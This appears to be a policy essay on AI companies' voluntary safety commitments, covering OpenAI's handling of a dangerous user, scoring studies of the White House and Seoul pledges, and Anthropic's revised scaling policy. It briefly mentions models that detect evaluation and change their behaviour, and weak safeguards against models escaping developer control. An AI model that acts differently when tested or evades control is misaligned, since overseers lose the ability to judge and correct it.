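Brothel owners in The Hague and OpenAI faced almost opposite incentives. An owner lost one tenant by wrongly turning away a sex worker but could lose the business by letting in a trafficking victim, so owners had reason to be too suspicious. In June 2025, OpenAI risked a complaint and bad publicity if it reported an innocent user, but it appears to have faced no penalty under Canadian law for failing to report a guilty one. The people who might die if it stayed silent were strangers. One would expect a firm in this position to report too little, though that doesn't prove money influenced OpenAI's decision.

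With so many users, errors are hard to avoid. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. This produces about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged user in 500 is dangerous. Suppose human reviewers then clear 99 percent of the innocent users and none of the dangerous ones. They would still send the police about 600 names, roughly 500 of them belonging to people who had planned nothing.

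The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. Large numbers are a fair reason to have a threshold, but they may not excuse this decision, because the leaders who met in the summer of 2025 examined about 10 cases, according to Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal. Reporting all of them would hardly have overwhelmed the police, although a lower threshold would have given the leaders many more cases to review.

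The two cases also affected privacy differently. The Hague's owners questioned every newcomer, including the great majority whom nobody suspected of anything, and police kept records of the answers. OpenAI's employees look closely at a much smaller share of users, after software has scanned for signs of misuse. They read a conversation before they discuss calling the police, so much of the loss of privacy happens whether or not they call. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already allowed but did not require the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

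In The Hague, the city designed the duty and the police decided who could work. Because both were public bodies, Proud could challenge the procedure before a regulator and win. OpenAI set and applied its own threshold for reporting users to the police, and only the company knew how it had done so. Potential shooting victims and users who might be reported had no say in the threshold.

A legal duty to report might favour the largest AI companies, as the licensing rules favoured the largest brothel owners. A company would need trained reviewers, outside experts and police contacts in every country where it has users. OpenAI can afford this more easily than a start-up. There is no evidence of this effect yet, because the duty isn't law.

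### Should a company report its users?

The main argument for reporting is that the company may be the only one that knows about a threat. A teenager who describes a shooting to a chatbot may tell nobody else, and the potential victims can't protect themselves from a plan they don't know about. The police can also combine a warning with what they already know, such as their earlier visits to Van Rootselaar's home.

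Chatbots may also make some users more dangerous, which would give their makers a stronger obligation than a phone company has. Specialists in assessing threats of violence told Mother Jones (*The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence*, 2026) that high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing, and several thought chatbots can speed up violent planning. One cautioned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence, since attackers usually have several motives. The specialists' evidence comes from confidential investigations, so outsiders can't check it.

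OpenAI has argued against reporting users to the police by citing their privacy and the distress an unexpected police visit can cause. People discuss violence with chatbots for many innocent reasons, such as to write a thriller, ask about the news or describe fears they would never act on. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish these conversations from real threats, but neither a model nor a reviewer can do so reliably from text alone.

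Reporting could also drive away the people who most need help. The brothel manager in The Hague expected coerced women to disappear if they had to meet the police. Someone with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to a crisis line, or switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors. This is a serious objection to reporting every violent remark, but a much weaker one to reporting someone who appears to be planning an attack. Letting that person keep talking to the chatbot protects nobody unless the conversation changes their mind.

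OpenAI accepted in 2025 that it should report some users, so the practical disagreement is over the threshold for reporting and who sets it. Eby's proposal for a national threshold would take that choice away from a company with a commercial interest in it. But a law that punished only missed warnings would give AI companies the same incentive as The Hague's owners, and they would probably report far too many people. Officials could reduce this risk by having trained specialists review cases before they reach local police, and by requiring companies to publish how many users they report. Police would also need to record how many warnings were useful, because companies can't find that out on their own.

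## The 2023 White House commitments and what sixteen companies did

In July 2023, long before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. These commitments were much broader than OpenAI's later promise about reporting dangerous users, and researchers have since checked all 16 companies against them.

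### Eight promises and their loopholes

The companies promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers before release, which is known as *red-teaming*;
2. share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal staff;
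4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with hidden watermarks;
6. publish each major model's abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. apply advanced AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology.

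The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the first seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

In the July version of the commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company therefore didn't have to run the promised tests on a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This added models from companies behind the frontier but still excluded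 the smaller models that a company sells alongside its best one.

The September version also added that companies had to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as their contracts allowed, although companies largely write their own contracts.

The promise to test had a bigger gap, which GovAI, a research organisation, points out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The text doesn't explicitly say how the results should affect the decision to release a model. Under a literal reading, a company could find that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise.

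### What the White House offered and threatened

The companies got favourable publicity and a chance to influence later rules. The text of the commitments describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said they contributed concrete practices to policymakers' discussions about new laws. A company that already followed those practices would have good reason to want them in a law.

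The threat of regulation was mild. The White House announced on the same day that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. In September, its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The White House set no penalty for breaking them, appointed nobody to check on the companies and gave no deadline for reporting progress. Judging by Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants, the lack of monitoring was more worrying than the mild threat.

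### Turning the promises into 30 questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the original text, and scores 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores.

The researchers scored each company only on what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score by deciding what to disclose. They started with documents such as technical reports and safety policies, then used an AI search tool to ask what each company had done on each question since the beginning of 2023, and read the pages it found. If a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its main one, such as OpenAI's o1. A company could score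 zero because it had published nothing relevant or because what it had published wasn't good enough.

Two of the researchers scored every question independently and recorded a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. They call the initial agreement "substantial", which seems generous. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of a set of yes-or-no questions, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up. They may have had little choice with promises this vague, but it means they settled some of the rules after seeing the companies' answers.

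The promise about trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content, shows how the scoring worked. The text says only that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", in a sentence that also mentions safety research, privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues made each of these four aims a separate question. They then had to decide what "empowering" meant, and gave a company the point only if it explicitly mentioned a trust and safety team and showed that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation.

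Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Google's documents described ethics reviews and impact assessments that its trust and safety team carried out before a launch, and Inflection had authorised its safety team to block malicious users. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee but scored zero because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and also scored zero.

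This is a defensible reading of the promise, but the result depends heavily on the labels companies use. OpenAI's committee may have had more power over a release than Google's reviewers did, but the score doesn't show whether it did. Inflection received its point for a document from 2023. Its founder, Mustafa Suleyman, left for Microsoft in 2024, so the document may no longer have described the company when the researchers scored it.

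### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 percent in the summary of their full paper and 54 percent in the shorter conference version. The individual scores average 53 percent. The differences between these averages hardly matter, because the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the answers.

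| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish abilities, limitations and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to major problems and educate people | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the summary) |

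The high score for labelling is misleading because eight companies received all four points automatically, since their main models didn't produce sound or images. Without these and a few other automatic points, the overall average falls to just under 50 percent.

First-round companies averaged 69 percent and second-round companies about 45 percent. Apple, the only third-round company, had only about five months between signing and the end of 2024. The second-round companies had 15 months, so lack of time probably doesn't explain much of their low average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises suited the first group's business better. Palantir, for example, joined in the second round and isn't known to train frontier models, so a promise to guard its model weights made little sense. Company size may also matter, since Inflection, a start-up, scored only 37 percent despite signing in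 the first round.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with about 41 percent for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone earned a company two of the four points for sharing information.

### Why companies kept some promises better than others

Companies did best when keeping a promise also helped them sell their products. The seven questions about public reporting allow the closest comparison, since they all concern what a company publishes about its model.

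Four of the seven questions cover what a customer needs to know. All 16 companies described what their model or system could do, 15 listed unsuitable uses, 12 described its limitations, and 12 described its intended uses. The other three questions are about dangers. Seven companies discussed harms to society such as bias, five reported tests for severe dangers such as help with making weapons, and five published the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies earned 86 percent of the available points on the customer questions and 35 percent on the danger questions.

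That is roughly what one would expect if firms keep a promise less well when it protects third parties. The comparison is imperfect because a biased model can harm customers too, and companies that don't train frontier models had fewer dangers to report. The gap was smaller among the seven first-round companies, at 89 percent versus 57 percent. OpenAI reversed the pattern, earning all three points for dangers but missing the points for limitations and intended uses.

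Scores on the promise to educate people were similarly split. Half the companies supported AI training for students and workers, who may become their customers, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Wang and colleagues scored this point strictly. They gave no credit for a $2 million education fund launched by Microsoft and OpenAI, because its description covered AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact.

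Private benefit doesn't fully explain the companies' behaviour. A company gains when outsiders find flaws in its products, so it has good reason to advertise a reward for finding them, yet half the companies scored zero on this promise. Some may have worried more about researchers publicising embarrassing flaws. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies' protections for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and that fear of legal action could discourage people from reporting problems.

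Vague wording gave the scorers a lot of influence over the scores, but it didn't consistently raise or lower them. The promises to advance safety research and to empower trust and safety teams come from the same sentence and are equally vague, yet twelve companies earned the point for research and only two earned the point for teams. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

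Secrecy probably explains much of the poor result on model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent in their summary, with 11 companies, including Palantir, at zero. In the detailed scores, however, Palantir has full marks because it isn't a frontier developer, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. Without Palantir, the average is 18 percent.

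A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, because a thief could copy a very expensive product. The low scores are therefore more likely to mean that companies didn't disclose their security measures than that they had none. Some silence is prudent, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help attackers. But each of the three points went to at least one developer. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, which is of little help to a thief. Other companies could safely have disclosed as much. Outsiders also have good reason to ask about security, because a company wouldn't suffer all the harm from an attack carried out with its stolen model, and so may spend less on security than the public would want.

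### Publishing a practice and carrying it out

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies for details of their progress. Inflection declined to comment. The other six said they used both internal and external testers to look for flaws. Anthropic, for instance, had tested Claude 3.5 with the British government's AI Safety Institute before releasing it.

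Wang and colleagues later found no public evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon and couldn't tell from Microsoft's documents whether outside experts had tested its models. The two companies may have done more testing than they disclosed, or may have made claims to the magazine that they couldn't support. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, warned that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

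The magazine rated the companies' red-teaming as good but thought they needed to do more to share information. Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers behind the later scoring study, reviewed the answers for the magazine and was more critical. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had mentioned working with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, and he wanted to know how this work reduced the risk. His own study didn't measure this, because it gave several companies a point for protecting children simply for having a partnership with Thorn or a similar organisation.

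Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from 2024, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws, but excluded important problems such as getting a model to help with misuse. The commitment was worded loosely enough that these programs arguably still met it. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments listed this danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be an early sign that a model could copy itself.

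Transformer also reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for the scheme, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that it covered such problems. If Transformer was right, OpenAI should have scored 77 percent, and Anthropic, with 80 percent, would have come first.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on its documents. But a Washington Post article cited by Transformer reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This is one person's account, and it doesn't contradict the score, because the rubric covers whether a company tests for the listed dangers, not whether it allows enough time or would delay a launch. If the account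 is accurate, though, OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o was close to symbolic compliance. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, thought that companies in general had adopted "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through.

### What would the companies have done anyway?

Even a reliable record of the companies' conduct wouldn't show how much the commitments changed it. In a hypothetical case, one company scores 80 percent but would have scored 78 without the commitments, while another scores 40 but would have scored 10. The commitments raised the second company's score by 30 points and the first's by only 2, even though the first scored twice as high.

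The leading companies were probably already doing much of what they promised. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), published by the law firm WilmerHale four days after the first announcement, describes red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* notes that many established companies used independent testers and that leaders in the field already discussed their models' limitations.

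The scoring didn't separate old practices from new ones. Wang and colleagues searched for anything the companies had done since January 2023, six months before the first commitments, and based some points on even older documents. Meta earned a point for using AI to address climate change based on a 2022 document, and Salesforce earned one for protecting children based on a document from 2019.

Economists studying Responsible Care could compare chemical companies inside and outside the programme, before and after it began. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments, and scored them once. They could have applied the same 30 questions to developers that hadn't signed, such as xAI and Mistral, and to every company's documents from before July 2023. That would have helped, though frontier developers are few and differ in many ways. President Biden's October 2023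 executive order also expanded on the commitments and applied to other technology companies, so a comparison with non-signers would understate any effect the two had together.

The commitments most likely had a real effect on arrangements that companies were less likely to make alone. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They had promised earlier that month to set up or join such a body, although they may already have been planning one. Bommasani told MIT Technology Review that relying on a company-funded organisation may not be in the spirit of the commitments, but that it could let competitors exchange safety information they would normally keep private. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. No other company earned the point for sharing information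 with the government.

Red-teaming and public descriptions of new models are less convincing evidence that the commitments changed companies' behavior, because companies had begun both before they signed and had commercial reasons to continue. The commitments probably described mostly what the leading developers were already doing. It is harder to tell whether they affected the weaker companies, because those companies published so little.

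Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making voluntary commitments, explaining what they have done about each one and what they changed. This would work better if companies also described their existing practices on the day they signed, because otherwise they could present those practices as new.

### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. The commitments were separate promises by the companies, and as Wang and colleagues note, the new administration didn't undo them. Their terms say they last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. No US federal law has met that condition, but a company could argue that newer rules in California and Europe overlap enough with the commitments to release it.

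The companies had less reason to advertise the commitments after the Biden administration, which had asked for them, left office. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that Anthropic deleted several from its site, including those on sharing information about risks and researching bias, apparently without announcing it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. Anthropic left up separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

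Clark may well have meant it, and deleting a promise from a website doesn't break it. But when no official is checking, outsiders have little to go on besides a company's own statements. In a study published later in 2025, Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments with what it had done, and suggested that other companies do the same.

Attention had already begun to move to newer promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which the company prepared for a summit in Paris that February, reports progress on the commitments from Seoul and from the earlier summit at Bletchley. In September 2026, the White House reached a new accord with developers.

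## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

In the White House commitments, companies promised to test their models but did not promise to hold back dangerous ones. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by each promising to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't avoid those risks. But each company wrote its own framework and could choose how much to promise in it, and several have since weakened their promises.

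### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the promises on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the 16 companies. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had also signed the White House commitments. The others were Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI. The British government's page on the commitments (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

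Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which would let outsiders check a company's judgment.

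The companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and they would judge that balance themselves. Their approaches could also "evolve", as long as the companies published their reasons.

Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about making such commitments compulsory, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The government already had some reason to doubt that companies would comply. Four developers had agreed at the earlier Bletchley summit to let officials test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had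 yet to provide access.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one by then. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two were Nvidia and a start-up called Magic. Four of the original 16 (Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute) and two Chinese companies that joined later (01.AI and Minimax) had promised a framework but not published one. IBM and Samsung aren't among the 12 either, so six of the original 16 apparently had no framework months after the deadline. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and finished it in August.

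Some of those that did publish would have had a framework anyway. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul.

### From a test to a decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example of how a framework works because the company said in November 2026 that it had reached one of the policy's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner, including AI that helps people build biological weapons.

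Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective resources behind a model by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply them by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

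Anthropic can combine its models' benchmark scores into an index and check whether the index is rising faster than before. But the policy doesn't specify which tests will settle the question, because the company thinks it is too early to do so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so publishing the results may not be enough for outsiders to judge the danger.

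The policy has two lists of safeguards for this threshold. The first contains Anthropic's own plans, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. The second describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to show, including that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the second list unilaterally.

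Every three to six months, Anthropic staff draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing models. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk rivals already create.

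Anthropic therefore sets the threshold, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has crossed it and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The main outside check applies when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits so much that readers can't judge it. Anthropic must then show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer can publish criticism, but Anthropic picks the reviewer, with the trust's approval, and doesn't have to follow the advice. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

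### Grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. They compared the 12 frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. A company scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent if its commitment was exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

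| Area | What a framework needed | Median score | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A way to classify known dangers, look for new ones and work out how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks | The most harm the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Security, limits on misuse, and evidence that safeguards work | 21% | 54% |
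| Governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each, xAI and Nvidia with 16 each, Magic with 11, Naver with 10 and Cohere with 8. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may have contributed to G42's third place.

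These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits from banks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

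The frameworks are weakest on points that matter particularly for the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, which makes a breach very hard to detect. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic's later policy gives its reviewers much of that freedom.

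The frameworks were also more precise about security than about misuse. Combining the best promises on protecting a model from theft would give a score of 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for preventing users from doing harm with it. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping its developer's control was 6 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while nobody yet knows how to control a highly capable AI reliably. That is probably the main reason for the gap, but a company would also lose a valuable asset if its model were stolen, whereas much of the harm from misuse would fall on strangers.

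Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, these reflect what companies published, not what they did. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Rankings also depend on what graders count. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent because its rating included safety work outside the frameworks.

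Rost compared AI companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including American regulation of medical devices, and rated the commitments the weakest in design. They are also the rules that govern the most capable models in practice. Rost made the ratings alone and presents the patterns in them as hypotheses for others to test.

### What happened when competition got harder

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. That August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks.

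The politicians had a good argument that Google had gone against the purpose of the promise, since people were already using the model while outsiders waited to learn how Google had tested it. It is harder to show that Google violated the promise's wording, because the companies had promised in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and limitations but hadn't said how soon after a release they would publish anything.

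xAI's case is more troubling. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's threshold, and the final framework, published the next month, left the thresholds out. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the draft it had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do so.

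Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. In the second version, the threshold for AI research included a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the third referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, although the Seoul text required companies to publish their reasons. They caution that a company can simplify a document without weakening its internal practices.

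Several companies also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

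This is partly reasonable, because withholding dangerous advice protects few people if anyone can already download a model that gives it. But each company can treat its rivals' conduct as a reason to relax its own safeguards, which leaves the others with a weaker standard to match. The people at risk are no safer because several companies endanger them by a similar amount.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

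Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did, and to pause if it couldn't. Much of what replaced that promise is a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself against.

Anthropic argued mainly that one company can't control the overall risk. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

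Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay. It will do so if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment probably wouldn't apply in a close race, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether commitments like this apply.

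Anthropic also kept its protections against models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, its channels for staff to report breaches, and its promise not to use contracts to stop employees raising safety concerns. It added the regular risk reports and the outside reviews. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, was initially sceptical of the reports. But he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 one disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to reveal.

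Mowshowitz was harsher about the dropped promise, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken commitments people relied on when making important decisions. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, one reader recalled employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise. The article concedes that this timing doesn't prove that money caused the change. But Anthropic had never had to halt development under the promise, so keeping it had required little of the company.

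### Two accounts of how fast Anthropic was moving

The new policy soon faced a test. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October. In a separate review, it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

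Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic's threshold appeared to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

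The August report may have been honest. METR's data ran until late October and included newer models, and its own staff disagreed about some of the findings. Its wider estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers can also become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast, so the August statement and the benchmark figures don't describe quite the same thing. Still, a company that decides for itself when it has reached a threshold has an obvious reason to decide late, and here outsiders with access to the company's data judged that it had underestimated how fast it was progressing.

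Anthropic allowed this scrutiny voluntarily and could redact anything. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

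METR is probably a better judge than the company, though it isn't entirely independent. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023. But it has criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) found that the part of the company's February risk report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

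When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy requires it to carry out its own list of safeguards, keep publishing risk reports, and submit any heavily redacted report for outside review, but not to stop. Under the earlier promise, Anthropic would have faced the question of a pause much more directly.

### A model in which pledges work

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use game theory to ask when competitors would keep safety promises. In their model, two teams race towards a prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a team can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. If the winner skipped them, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

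In their main example, the prize is worth 10,000, a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe team moves one and a half times as fast. If an unsafe winner has a 50 percent chance of disaster, each team can expect to earn these amounts per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

A team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both teams therefore skip precautions and earn 38.5, although they would have earned 51 if both had been careful.

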